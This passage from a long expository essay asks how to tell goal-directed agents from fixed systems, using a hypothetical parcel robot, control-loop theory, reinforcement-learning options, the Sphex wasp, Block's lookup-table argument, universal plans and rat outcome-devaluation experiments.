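Let both gains be 99 and the desired ground speed r₂ be 1 metre per second. On a still floor, the higher loop sets the wheel-speed reference r₁ to 1.00 and the robot travels at 0.990 metres per second. The robot then rolls onto the walkway, which carries it forward at 0.4 metres per second. The wheel-speed reference drops to 0.60, and the ground speed barely changes, from 0.990 to 0.994. The sub-goal has fallen by 40 per cent while the goal has stayed the same. If a heavy parcel would slow uncontrolled wheels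 by 0.5 metres per second, the lower loop reduces the loss to 0.005, and the higher loop hardly has to respond. (A real controller also needs the higher loop to react more slowly than the lower one, or the two are likely to oscillate.)

An observer who records only the robot's wheel movements would think that its goal for speed had changed. To find out which quantity the robot is controlling, the observer has to disturb each candidate quantity separately and see which disturbance the robot counteracts.

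Several higher units can use the same lower one. *From representations to servomechanisms to oscillators* compares Powers's scheme with the psychologist Randy Gallistel's "lattice hierarchy", which allows this. The robot, for instance, would use the same wheel-speed loop for the trip to the plate and the trip down the corridor.

When the barrier is in the corridor, the robot comes to rest against it, and its ground speed is zero however fast its wheels turn. The error in the higher loop is then 1, which the loop multiplies by 99, setting the wheel-speed reference to 99 metres per second. The wheels spin as fast as the motor allows. Changing a reference works very well on a walkway but is useless against a barrier, because it relies on the lower loop still having its usual effect on the higher variable.

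Powers proposed that a separate process, which he called reorganisation, handles failures of this kind. When error persists in the variables that matter most to an organism, its control loops change. Gains rise or fall, and a higher loop's output connects to lower loops it did not use before. The changes are random in direction, much as a bacterium tumbles and sets off again, and they slow down when the error shrinks. This trial-and-error learning differs from means-ends reorganisation, in which the system replaces a sub-goal, possibly at once, without changing any of its loops.

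Powers's theory can also account for a quick switch. The ninth of its eleven levels handles "if this, then that" programs, including the kind that TOTE units describe. A robot with such a level could change from the corridor to the plate on its first attempt. But the program would then explain the switch, and the theory explains much less about where programs come from than about how loops behave. The evidence also concerns loops more than programs. *From representations to servomechanisms to oscillators* notes that all the data Powers himself presented came from people controlling what appeared on a screen, although it still predicts that control loops will be part of the foundation of all the life sciences.

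### What a detour is worth

None of these mechanisms determines when a detour is worth making. Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, provides a way to decide. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh (1999) extended its mathematics from single steps to longer courses of action, which they called options. An option consists of an initiation set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy that assigns actions while it is running, and a stopping rule that gives the probability that it ends in each state. For example, the robot can start the option "go to the plate" anywhere on the open floor. The policy steers the robot towards the plate, and the option ends when it gets there.

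Options take different lengths of time, so the agent needs a way of comparing a short one with a long one. Let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies the value of a reward for every step it has to wait. If option o starts in state s, lasts k steps, brings rewards r₁ to r_k and ends in state s′, its value is

Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1)r_k + γ^k max Q(s′, o′)],

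where E means the average over everything that might happen and the maximum is over the options o′ that the agent can choose next. The equation counts what the agent collects on the way, and then adds the value of the place where the option leaves it, shrunk by the time it took to get there.

If reaching the shelf is worth 1, nothing else brings any reward, and the discount factor is 0.9 per metre, then the 10-metre corridor is worth 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349. We can value the other route by working backwards from the shelf. The door is 1 metre from the shelf, so being at the open door is worth 0.9. The plate is 8 metres from the door, so having just pressed it is worth 0.9⁸ × 0.9 = 0.387. The start is 5 metres from the plate, so the whole 14-metre route is worth 0.9⁵ × 0.387 = 0.229.

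With the corridor open, the robot should take it, since that route is worth 0.349 and the plate route 0.229. When someone closes the corridor, its value falls to 0 and the plate is the better choice. If the plate no longer operates the door, the plate route is worth 0 too. If nobody wants the parcel delivered, the 1 at the end of both routes becomes 0 and the robot has no reason to go anywhere. All of the plate's value in this calculation comes from the shelf.

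The values also predict what the robot should do when the corridor is only partly blocked. Suppose crates in the corridor lengthen the route to 13 metres. The route is then worth 0.254, and the robot should still use it. At 15 metres it is worth 0.206, and the robot should go to the plate. A rule such as "at an obstacle, drive to the nearest floor plate" would send the robot to the plate in both cases. Waiting also lowers the value of a trip. If the robot moves at 1 metre per second and the door opens 12 seconds after the press, the trip takes 18 seconds and its value drops to 0.150. That is still above zero, so the robot should wait.

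An agent that always runs an option to its end will be slow to notice trouble. Suppose the corridor closes when the robot is already 3 metres along it. Carrying on is worth 0, while driving back and taking the plate route, 17 metres in all, is worth 0.167. Sutton and his colleagues proved that an agent with correct values does no worse, on average, if it breaks off an option whenever continuing is worth less than choosing again.

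Animals and people may not always break off a routine when it stops serving their goal. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, argue that a goal-directed process chooses between single actions and whole habitual sequences, which then run as units. They used a two-stage decision task to test a prediction of this view, that someone who begins with a habitual choice should tend to follow it with another. If they are right, the same person can choose a routine because of where it leads and then carry out its middle steps without checking them. An obstacle halfway through a routine would then test something different from an obstacle at its start.

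### Where sub-goals come from

The robot's designer could have told it that plates are worth considering. An agent without such help has to find its own sub-goals. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) describes two ways the agent might give them value. It can store the value of states that have led to success before, or it can work out by planning that a state would be useful, even if it has never visited that state as a sub-goal.

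Learning from past success tends to pick out bottlenecks, which are states that many successful routes pass through. The doorway between two rooms is the usual example. In 2001 Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto wrote a program that looked for states that appeared repeatedly on successful trips but not on failed ones, and created options for reaching them. Such a program would do badly with the parcel robot. As long as the corridor is open, no good route to the shelf goes near the plate, so the program would have no basis in the robot's successful trips for picking it out. The robot would have to discover the plate's use by planning, or learn it after the corridor had closed.

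Sub-goals can also reduce the computation needed for planning. Suppose the robot has 3 possible moves at each metre. A planner that checks every sequence of 14 moves must check 3¹⁴, or 4,782,969, sequences. If it plans the routes to the plate, from the plate to the door, and from the door to the shelf separately, it must check 3⁵ + 3⁸ + 3¹, or 6,807. The reduction depends on choosing good places to stop, because most places on the floor would only make the route longer.

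Alec Solway and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, worked out mathematically which division of a set of tasks would best help an agent learn to solve them, and ran four experiments to see whether people find it. In one, people who had learned a small network of places had to choose a site for a bus stop, and they favoured the bottleneck that was optimal under the theory. Carlos Correa and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, proposed that a good set of sub-goals maximises the reward a plan brings minus the effort of finding it. They analysed 11,117 small networks and tested 806 people on 30 of them. People's choices of sub-goals fitted this theory better than two rival theories of optimal division. But a simple measure called betweenness centrality, which is roughly the share of shortest routes that pass through a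 place, fitted better still. Correa and colleagues point out that this measure approximates their theory, so people may be using it as a shortcut. It is also possible that people choose busy junctions for some other reason and save effort as a side effect.

People's sub-goals do more than save effort on the current task. In later experiments published in 2025, Correa and colleagues had people write small programs that moved a character around, so that how they divided the task into parts was visible on the screen. People reused parts more often than was needed to keep either the routes or the programs short.

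These experiments show how people divide tasks whose layout they already know. The parcel robot has to invent a sub-goal because a familiar means has just failed, which the experiments do not show anyone doing. *Reaching Into the Unknown* (Gozli and Dolcini, 2018) comes closer in its discussion of exploration. Someone who presses an unfamiliar button and sees a light come on has caused the light but has not controlled it, because she did not know that the two were connected. Afterwards she can press the button to turn on the light. Similarly, a robot that rolls over the plate by accident and hears the door open can later press the plate in order to open the door. On this account, exploration is not aimless, because the explorer still controls her own movements at the lower levels and leaves only the higher goal open.

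Whether a route counts as new also depends on the goal. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that an agent groups together all the courses of action that serve its goal equally well. For someone who only wants to get to the park, every street that leads there belongs to one group. If she also wants coffee, the streets that pass her favourite café form a separate group. The proposal is theoretical, but it gives a reason not to count every change of path as means-ends reorganisation. A robot that drives to the left of a pillar on Monday and to the right on Tuesday has not reorganised its means if both paths serve its goal equally well.

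### Guidance from larger wholes

The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock also explain goal-directedness by levels, but their higher level is a physical structure, a "field", that surrounds a smaller thing and directs it. The polarised light of the sky directs the dung beetle, for example. In an embryo, broad chemical gradients guide single cells, and signals from the gradient push a stray cell back on course. Babcock and McShea suggest that the same scheme applies in the brain. When a swimmer heads out to sea to escape noisy children, on their account, a large-scale pattern of neural activity that corresponds to wanting quiet directs the smaller motor centres nested within it.

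They argue for fields on the grounds that stored instructions can't correct for disturbances. If a beetle followed a complete list of its footfalls, one knock could send it wrong for the rest of the trip, but a beetle that steers by the sky can recover from wherever it ends up. Similarly, a stored sequence of wheel turns fails after the parcel robot's first bump, but the robot can correct itself if it can see where it is.

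Powers's higher loop also directs a lower one, but it perceives the result and changes the lower loop's reference accordingly, so influence runs both ways. In Babcock and McShea's theory, direction runs only downwards, from the field to the thing inside it. Size matters in their theory but not in the others. In GPS, for example, one goal is higher than another because the second is a precondition for the first, and both may be single lines in the same memory.

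The theory also differs on evolution. Rails, a family of ground-dwelling birds, evolved flightlessness more than once on the atoll of Aldabra. Babcock and McShea count this as a goal-directed trend, though not as agency, with the island's ecology as the guiding field. "Guidance by a higher level" therefore covers cases in which nothing holds a goal fixed and looks for another means, so an observer cannot use it to tell which systems will take up the plate. Babcock and McShea say that the theory explains goal-directedness where it occurs but does not predict whether a given thing will show it.

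### When the means fails

How the robot responds to a closed corridor should therefore depend on how it works. If a planner of the GPS type can see the barrier from the start, it should work out the other route and go directly to the plate on its first attempt. If its list of operators doesn't include the fact that the plate opens the door, it should halt with no plan.

A robot that runs fixed TOTE units should repeat the blocked action as long as its test fails. It will switch to the plate only if someone has already written that branch into its plan, and it will then switch as quickly as the planner does. A robot that runs Powers's loops should first increase its effort, spinning its wheels against the barrier. If it has no program for the case, it should then start to vary its behaviour at random and find the plate, if at all, after much useless movement.

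The options framework makes two predictions, because the values can come from two sources. A robot that plans with a model of the building sets the corridor's value to 0 as soon as it learns of the barrier. A robot that only stores values from experience still has a value of 0.349 for the corridor. Suppose its stored value for the plate route is 0.229, and each failure lowers the corridor's value by a tenth. The two routes are level after four failures, and the corridor falls to 0.206 after the fifth, so the robot makes five failed trips to the corridor before the plate route has the higher value.

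People do not switch sub-goals as reliably as the planner does. Molinaro and Collins describe experiments in which people had to reach either of two equally distant targets on a grid as fast as possible. After they had planned a path to one target, a disruption moved them closer to the other. The best response was to change targets, but they typically stuck to their original plan, even though they had a goal and the information to see that their sub-goal was no longer the best means to it. A robot that keeps weaving between the crates when the corridor has reached 15 metres may likewise be sticking to a plan.

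A complete barrier distinguishes the two kinds of robot more clearly than the crates do, but only in the early attempts. On the first attempt, the planner goes to the plate and the robot with stored values goes to the barrier. By the sixth, both drive to the plate.

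## Fixed systems that can look goal-directed

A robot can also drive to the plate on its first attempt without a plan or a stored value for the route, if its designer gave it a fixed response that happens to suit a closed corridor. Such fixed systems range from a chain of reflexes to a table that lists every possible situation, and the simple ones are much easier to tell from goal-directed agents.

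### Chains and steered movements

In a reflex chain, each action produces the stimulus that triggers the next action. Suppose touching a barrier makes the parcel robot turn right, which brings the plate into view. The sight of the plate makes it drive forward, the click of the plate makes it turn towards the door, and the light from the open door makes it drive through. On film this would look like a detour with a well-chosen sub-goal, but the order of the steps comes from the layout of the building.

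An observer can detect the chain by doing one of its steps in advance. If someone puts a brick on the plate, so that the robot can see from the barrier that the door is open, a robot with a goal hierarchy has no reason to visit the plate. A robot running the chain still goes there because the barrier still triggers the turn. Undoing a step is less informative, because a robot carried back to the barrier starts the chain again and looks persistent.

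A fixed action pattern is a movement that, once triggered, runs to its end in much the same form in every member of a species. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described the classic case in 1938. When a nesting greylag goose sees an egg just outside her nest, she stretches out her neck, puts her bill on the far side of the egg and rolls it back towards her. Small sideways movements of her bill keep the wobbling egg on course. When Lorenz and Tinbergen took the egg away after the roll had begun, the goose could carry on pulling her bill back over empty ground, but the sideways movements stopped. They concluded that the pull needs the egg only to start it, while the steering needs continuous contact with the egg.

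The goose uses feedback to correct the egg's direction, but not to control whether it arrives. An experimenter who only nudged the egg sideways would see the goose correct every disturbance and could mistake this steering for control of the arrival. Removing the egg tests for that control. The equivalent test for the robot is to lift the parcel off its back halfway through the trip. If the robot can feel the weight and its goal is "parcel on shelf", it should stop or go after the parcel. A robot that runs a fixed trip and only steers between the walls will continue to the shelf without the parcel.

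Even so, finishing the roll without the egg does not rule out a goal at a higher level. If Dezfouli and Balleine are right that people choose whole sequences for their outcomes and then run them without checking each step, the goose may have started the roll to retrieve the egg. The observer should therefore also watch what she does next, especially whether she tries a different movement if she keeps losing the egg with the usual one. A single switch between two built-in movements would still be weak evidence of a goal, since even spinal reflexes can adjust to the position of the body.

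### Rules that use the world as memory

A fixed robot that checks the results of its actions is harder to tell from a goal-directed agent. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, does not count a robot as reactive if it follows a plan without checking that its actions have the intended effects. The parcel robot could be reactive with only four rules. If the corridor is open, it drives down it. Otherwise, if the door is open, it drives through the door. If both are closed and it is at the plate, it presses the plate, and if it is anywhere else, it drives to the plate.

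The robot needs no memory to follow these rules, because the open door shows that someone has pressed the plate. If a passer-by shuts the door, the robot goes back and presses the plate again. If the brick is on the plate, the robot skips the plate, and if the corridor reopens, it stops taking the detour. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* describes planning of this general type, in which the system chooses its next action after every step from the current state alone.

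This kind of robot has trouble when two situations look the same but call for different actions. Suppose the door opens 12 seconds after the press and stays open for 6 seconds. The robot presses the plate, drives 8 metres at 1 metre per second, and finds the door shut. The door looks the same as it would if nobody had pressed the plate, so the last rule sends the robot back towards the plate. When the door opens, the robot is 4 metres away. If it can see the door from there, it turns round and gets through 16 seconds after the press, 4 seconds later than if it had waited at the door. If it can't, it returns to the plate, presses again, and may repeat the trip indefinitely.

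A designer can add a timer to make the robot wait at a slow door, so waiting there only rules out the version without memory. A better test for the version with a timer is to let the robot see someone cut the wire between the plate and the door. Its rules include the plate but not the reason for pressing it, so the robot will keep going there. A system with a goal hierarchy drops the plate as a sub-goal as soon as it registers that pressing the plate no longer opens the door.

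### The *Sphex* wasp

For decades, the *Sphex* wasp was a favourite example among philosophers and computer scientists of an animal whose fixed behaviour looks goal-directed. In the engineer Dean Wooldridge's 1963 version, a female wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it on the threshold, goes inside to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and checks the burrow again. Wooldridge wrote that this once happened forty times. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mechanical behaviour, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for some thirty years.

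*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the observation in 1879. Fabre repeated the trick forty times on one wasp, and other wasps in that colony were equally stubborn. But his essay also describes a second colony, where after two or three attempts a wasp took the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight into the burrow. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. Fabre treated these wasps as exceptions without saying why.

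The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the experiment around 1900. On two consecutive days, their wasp dragged the prey straight in after they had moved it four times, and on the last day she did so after seven. A popular book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells (1931) reported Fabre's forty repetitions and the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph. Wooldridge listed this book among his references, but his own version left out both the Peckhams' wasp and Fabre's name. His readers in engineering and computing knew little about wasps, and without Fabre's name they could not easily check the story.

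Later experiments also gave mixed results. In the 1930s and 1940s, the Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends found that a related wasp repeated the routine up to twenty times before breaking it off. In 1959 Walter Teschner confirmed that maximum, but found that another species repeated the routine no more than three or four times. Jane Brockmann (1985) tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey to fifteen different positions near the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the routine and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Keijzer concludes that the familiar story about the wasps is misleadingly one-sided.

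The corrected story does not show that the wasps plan. A wasp that drops the inspection on the fifth occasion could have learned to do so over the first four, or its response could simply have weakened with repetition. A long run of inspections does not show that the wasp has no goal, either. Some wasps turn round inside the burrow, so they have to go in before they can grasp the prey from the front. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly useful, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need to make the visit unnecessary, for example by giving the wasp room to turn outside, and see whether it still goes in on the first trial.

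One of Teschner's wasps came closer to means-ends reorganisation. Her burrow was on a steep sandy slope, and six times the caterpillar slid away before she could turn and grasp it. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle instead of the end, dragged it above the entrance, and held it back with her legs while she turned. This was a new means to the same end. However, it came after six failures, and Teschner reports it for only one wasp. Caterpillars often slide on such slopes, so the wasp may have met the problem before.

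Baerends found stronger evidence against a simple chain in a different part of the same behaviour. His wasps looked after several nests at once and inspected each one before bringing it more food. He replaced a nest with a plaster one that he could open, and changed the number of caterpillars inside. What a wasp found when she inspected the nest affected how much she brought for the rest of that day and the next. By then the nest contents were no longer in front of her, so she must have kept some record of them. A rule that sets the number of caterpillars by the state of the larva would still explain this, but it would have to include memory.

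### A table for every case

No experiment on the wasps could exclude every fixed system, because a lookup table can reproduce any finite record of behaviour. Suppose an observer records what the parcel robot senses and does at each moment for a day. An engineer could copy that record into a second robot, which would do the same things if it received the same inputs.

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a table of replies that is completed before the test, which makes it a stronger rival than a table compiled afterwards, which can't predict future behaviour. He was arguing against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. English has finitely many words, and a person can type only so much in an hour, so there are finitely many possible hour-long conversations. Block imagines programmers who list all those in which one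 party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each new sentence, it searches again for conversations that begin with everything typed so far, until the hour is up.

The machine replies sensibly throughout, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun earlier. Block extends the argument to robots. He says an intelligent being could have senses that register only finitely many images, just as a newspaper photograph consists of finitely many dots. In a limited time, such a being can receive only finitely many sequences of input, and programmers could in principle list a suitable response to each.

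The obvious objection to Block's machine is that its table would be too large to build. Block takes an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. That reply works for his purpose, but someone testing an actual robot can ignore a table that would not fit in the universe.

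Block also describes a smaller, more realistic machine. It would store some conversations as branching trees, so that it stored shared openings only once, and fall back on a set of tricks when it had no suitable entry. He thinks this machine might do as well as most people, who get bored, misread sentences and wander off the subject.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes a different step of the argument, holding that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, a questioner might be able to tell from the conversation alone that the machine isn't intelligent. The clearest opportunity comes after the hour is up, when the table has no more entries. But Block points out that people cannot carry on a conversation for ever either, and that his programmers can prepare a table for a conversation of any fixed length.

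An observer can expose an incomplete table in the parcel robot by testing it in a situation the table's author left out. The table then gives either no answer or the answer for a familiar case that looks similar, while a planner can still work out a route. If the table covers every case that could arise during the test, observing the robot's behaviour cannot distinguish the table from a planner. The observer then has to look inside the robot or use a Bayesian comparison that penalises the table for its length.

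### Universal plans

In the late 1980s, roboticists argued about whether to build such tables on purpose. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed that a planner should prepare a robot's responses in advance and combine them into one "universal plan". The robot follows different parts of the plan depending on what happens around it, including sabotage. It doesn't need to replan when something goes wrong, because the planner has already prepared a response.

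Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning* (1989) that there are too many possible situations to list in a table. Each yes-or-no feature, such as whether the door is open, doubles the number of situations. Ten features give 1,024, 20 give about a million, and 40 give about 1.1 trillion. Writing one entry per second without a break, a designer would need 12 days to finish the table for 20 features and about 35,000 years for 40. Memory makes the table even larger, because a robot that chooses its action from its last two readings of 20 features needs as many entries as one with 40 features and no memory.

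Ginsberg's main argument is that for most universal plans, no compact circuit can compute the same answers as the written-out table. Suppose the robot has n binary features and only has to decide whether to act. It has two choices in each of the 2ⁿ situations, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible plans.

Now suppose the circuit contains g gates, each of which takes two inputs and gives one output. There are 16 types of gate. Each of the 2g gate inputs, and the wire that controls the action, can connect to any of the g gates or n sensors. The number of different circuits is therefore at most

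16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1).

If this number is smaller than the number of plans, some plans have no circuit of that size. With 20 features, the two numbers are equal at about 31,000 gates, and nearly all plans need more than 30,000. With 40 features, nearly all plans need more than 15 billion gates, about half a million times as many.

The calculation covers arbitrary plans, including ones where a robot's response to a closed door depends on irrelevant details. Useful plans are usually much more orderly. Suppose three of the parcel robot's 20 features record whether the corridor is open, whether the door is open and whether the robot is at the plate. The rule "if the answer to all three is no, drive to the plate" ignores the other 17 features, so it covers 2¹⁷, or 131,072, situations. Schoppers also based much of his defence on the order in real planning problems.

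In 1989, *AI Magazine* (Vol. 10, No. 4) printed Ginsberg's attack with replies from Schoppers and David Chapman, and a further answer from Ginsberg. One dispute was about a robot that has to stack nine toy blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". The blocks allow more than 9! (362,880) situations, and Ginsberg thought handling that many was impractical unless the sensors gave unusually helpful information. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman described a reactive system called Blockhead that solves the problem efficiently. A system that handles a large number of situations is therefore not necessarily planning.

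Ginsberg had noticed that sensors can do much of the work without an observer seeing it. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had already produced a universal plan for the fruitcake problem, but he gave his system sensors that reported how much of the word was complete and which block it had to move first. In the extreme case, a sensor could report "take action 1 now", and a one-line rule would look highly intelligent. An observer who wants to know whether the robot works out its own sub-goals therefore has to check what its sensors report, because if one reports "plate needed", something else has already found the sub-goal.

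Another of Ginsberg's examples suggests a way to test compact rules. Someone is trying to put one block on top of another, but a baby keeps moving the first block. A simple reactive rule fetches the block back every time. Ginsberg says he might carry both blocks at once, put the second block down first, or lock the baby in the bathroom. His choice could depend on whose baby it is, which is irrelevant in an ordinary block-stacking problem.

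Compact rules save space by ignoring most features of the situation, so an experimenter should make one of the ignored features matter. A crate could block the way from the plate to the door, in the robot's view. The rule with three features would still send the robot to the plate, while a planner should look for another way or stay where it is. The obstacle should also be one the designer was unlikely to expect, since Ginsberg himself did not deny that designers can plan for all the reasonably likely contingencies.

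### Adapting before or after the robot is finished

Schoppers's planner worked out the robot's responses before the robot met the closed door, much as Block's programmers wrote their replies before anyone typed a question. Whether such a system counts as an agent depends partly on whether one includes the process that made it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to block a pipe greatly reduces the flow of water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent by this definition.

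Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slides the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. When someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, these chances swap, and a mouse that knows about the change should go left. It should also go left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slides the wrong way with probability 0.75.

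The same method can distinguish a goal from a sub-goal. Suppose the experimenter gives out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse cared about its position only as a means to the cheese, changes in the ice should no longer affect its choice. Likewise, if the plate no longer opens the door, a parcel robot that knows this should act the same whether or not the plate has become easier to press.

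Whether the mouse can adapt to a change depends on how it finds out about it. Kenton and colleagues let the mouse learn over repeated trials, all with the change in place, and then examine the decision rule it settles on. Making the change in a single trial after learning has finished is a different intervention, and a mouse that learns only from earlier trials cannot adapt to it.

Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat by itself as an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room and make the room colder. But they count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process counts as an agent because training in a different environment would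 have produced a different policy. The frozen policy is generally not an agent on its own. It is part of an agent only when the system includes its training.

They include the creation process because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from it. By the same reasoning, natural selection could count as part of the adapting system, but for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of flight, that would tell us little about what a single chick is doing.

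In a stricter test, the experimenter stops the training, changes what an action does, gives the system information about the change, and scores its first response. Suppose the plate now locks the door and a lever on the wall opens it. A planner like GPS needs only a correction to its list of operators, and the same program will then send the robot to the lever. A frozen policy that learned to press the plate and cannot use the new information will still press it, which locks the door.

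If a policy covers every possible history, the planner's policy has not changed either, because it already included "go to the lever after learning that the lever opens the door". Kenton and colleagues work with decision rules for particular decisions, and they acknowledge that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes. The experimenter can avoid this difficulty by asking whether the robot, as its designers left it, changes its action to suit the new effect.

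A table with an entry for the lever would also pass. The experimenter can make such entries harder to prepare by choosing the new effect at random after the robot is finished. If the door opens only after the robot presses four of ten plates in the right order, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possible orders. A table needs an entry for each, while a planner needs only the order that applies. But if the experimenter shows the robot the order by numbering the plates, the rule "press the plates in numerical order" is enough for all 5,040.

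## First step: find out whether the outcome controls the action

Pressing four plates in the right order helps a robot deliver a parcel, but the robot may instead be trying to open the door, get to the far side, or press numbered plates. A change of means is evidence for a goal only once the observer has shown which goal the system is pursuing, and experimenters often skip this step. Molinaro and Collins note that most studies train or instruct their subjects to follow an objective the experimenter has chosen, and tend to ignore the goals the subjects already have.

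The remedy is to interfere with the outcome first and leave the means alone. If the outcome controls the action, the action should change.

### Disturbing a candidate goal

If a system controls a variable, a disturbance should move that variable much less than physics alone would predict. Powers, and later the psychologist Richard Marken, turned this into a procedure called the test for the controlled variable. The observer guesses which variable the system controls, chooses a disturbance that would change it, calculates how far it would move if nothing opposed the disturbance, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves as far as predicted, the guess was wrong. If it moves much less, the observer looks for the action that opposed the disturbance and checks that the system can sense the variable. Covering the relevant sensor should stop the system from opposing the disturbance.

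Suppose the parcel robot's shelf is on wheels. On five trips, the observer moves it sideways by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 metres from its usual place. If the robot is only driving to the usual spot, its final distance from the shelf will equal the shift, and the variance of that distance will be (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2 square metres. The robot actually stops at −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.1 metres from the shelf, a variance of 0.008 square metres. This is only 0.4 per cent of the predicted variance, so the robot is not aiming for the usual spot.

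This leaves at least two candidates for what the robot is controlling, its own distance from the shelf and the parcel's. Moving the shelf disturbs both equally, so the observer needs a disturbance that affects only one, such as sliding the parcel 30 centimetres to the left on the robot's back. A robot that controls its own position will park as usual and leave the parcel 30 centimetres to the left of its usual place. If it controls the parcel's position, it will park 30 centimetres further to the right.

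Even in a very simple task, the obvious guess about what a person is controlling can be wrong. In a tracking experiment, two people used a mouse to keep a cursor level with a target that moved up and down at random. They seemed to be controlling the vertical distance between cursor and target, but they could have been controlling the angle of the line from one to the other, which is also zero when they are level. The experimenter separated these possibilities by varying the horizontal gap from 0 to 20 centimetres. A vertical error of 1 centimetre makes an angle of about 11° across a gap of 5 centimetres but only about 3° across 20, so someone who controls the angle should track less accurately when the gap is wide.

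Both people did. A simulated controller of the angle accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in their accuracy across gaps, and a simulated controller of distance for 51 per cent. The distance controller fits better if we assume that people overlook small vertical errors when the gap is wide. With a separate threshold for ignoring errors fitted at each of four gaps, it matched their overall accuracy as well as an angle controller with a little added noise, but it was still worse at predicting the cursor's movements from moment to moment. Two people are a small sample, though this kind of work does not depend on averages. *Models and their worlds* describes testing a working model against one person at a time.

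Powers's theory also explains why just recording stimuli and responses can mislead. According to an article in The Psychologist, the theory predicts that when someone controls an input well, there will be no reliable statistical relationship between the input and the person's output. The output cancels the disturbances, so the input hardly varies, and an observer looking for a correlation could conclude that the input didn't matter.

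A thermostat and a robot's wheel-speed loop both pass the test for the controlled variable, so passing identifies something the system controls but doesn't show that it is the top-level goal. The test also needs an outcome that the system can keep correcting. A food pellet either arrives or it doesn't, so the experimenter has no continuing outcome to disturb. Psychologists who study rats have therefore changed the pellet's value to the rat instead.

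### Making the outcome unwanted

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the standard experiment in 1981. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind free. The experimenters then taught the rats to avoid one of the foods by giving them lithium chloride, which makes them ill, after they ate it. One group learned to avoid the earned pellet, and the other learned to avoid the free one. When the experimenters returned the lever, the rats that had learned to avoid the earned pellet pressed less than the others (*A Theory of Actions and Habits*, 2019). Since the groups differed only in which food had lost its value, the rats must have connected pressing with a particular pellet. Later researchers found the same effect in monkeys and people.

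During the test, pressing produced nothing. If it had kept producing a pellet that now disgusted the rat, even a rat with a pure habit would have pressed less, because it would have learned from the punishment. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings this pellet and that this pellet makes it ill. In this respect, outcome devaluation is a probe trial. The rats may still press a little, as Dickinson's did, so the comparison is with the control group, not with zero.

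Experimenters give the pellets back after the test to check that the aversion was real. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) describes a 1980 experiment in which Adams trained rats for five days and then made the sucrose pellets unattractive. In the test without pellets, these rats pressed as much as the controls. They pressed less once the pellets returned, so they had acquired the aversion but had not used it to decide whether to press.

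Adams suspected that long training was the reason. In 1982 he rewarded every press and let some rats earn 100 pellets and others 500. Devaluation reduced pressing in the first group but not in the second. He went on to show that practice alone did not explain this difference. Rats that made about 500 presses for only 100 pellets still responded to devaluation if they trained over two days, but not if they trained over ten. In another experiment, rats that earned 100 pellets and received many more free while the lever was withdrawn also kept pressing after devaluation. Eating the reward often therefore seems to matter as well as pressing for it.

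The reward schedule also affects whether the outcome controls the action. On a ratio schedule, a rat gets a pellet after, say, every ten presses on average, so doubling its rate from 20 to 40 presses a minute doubles its pellets from two to four a minute. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available after, say, a minute on average, and the next press collects it. The same doubling then raises the yield only from about 0.95 to 0.98 pellets a minute. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues found that rats trained on ratio schedules pressed less after devaluation but rats trained on interval schedules did not, even when the experimenters matched the probability of reward or the time between rewards.

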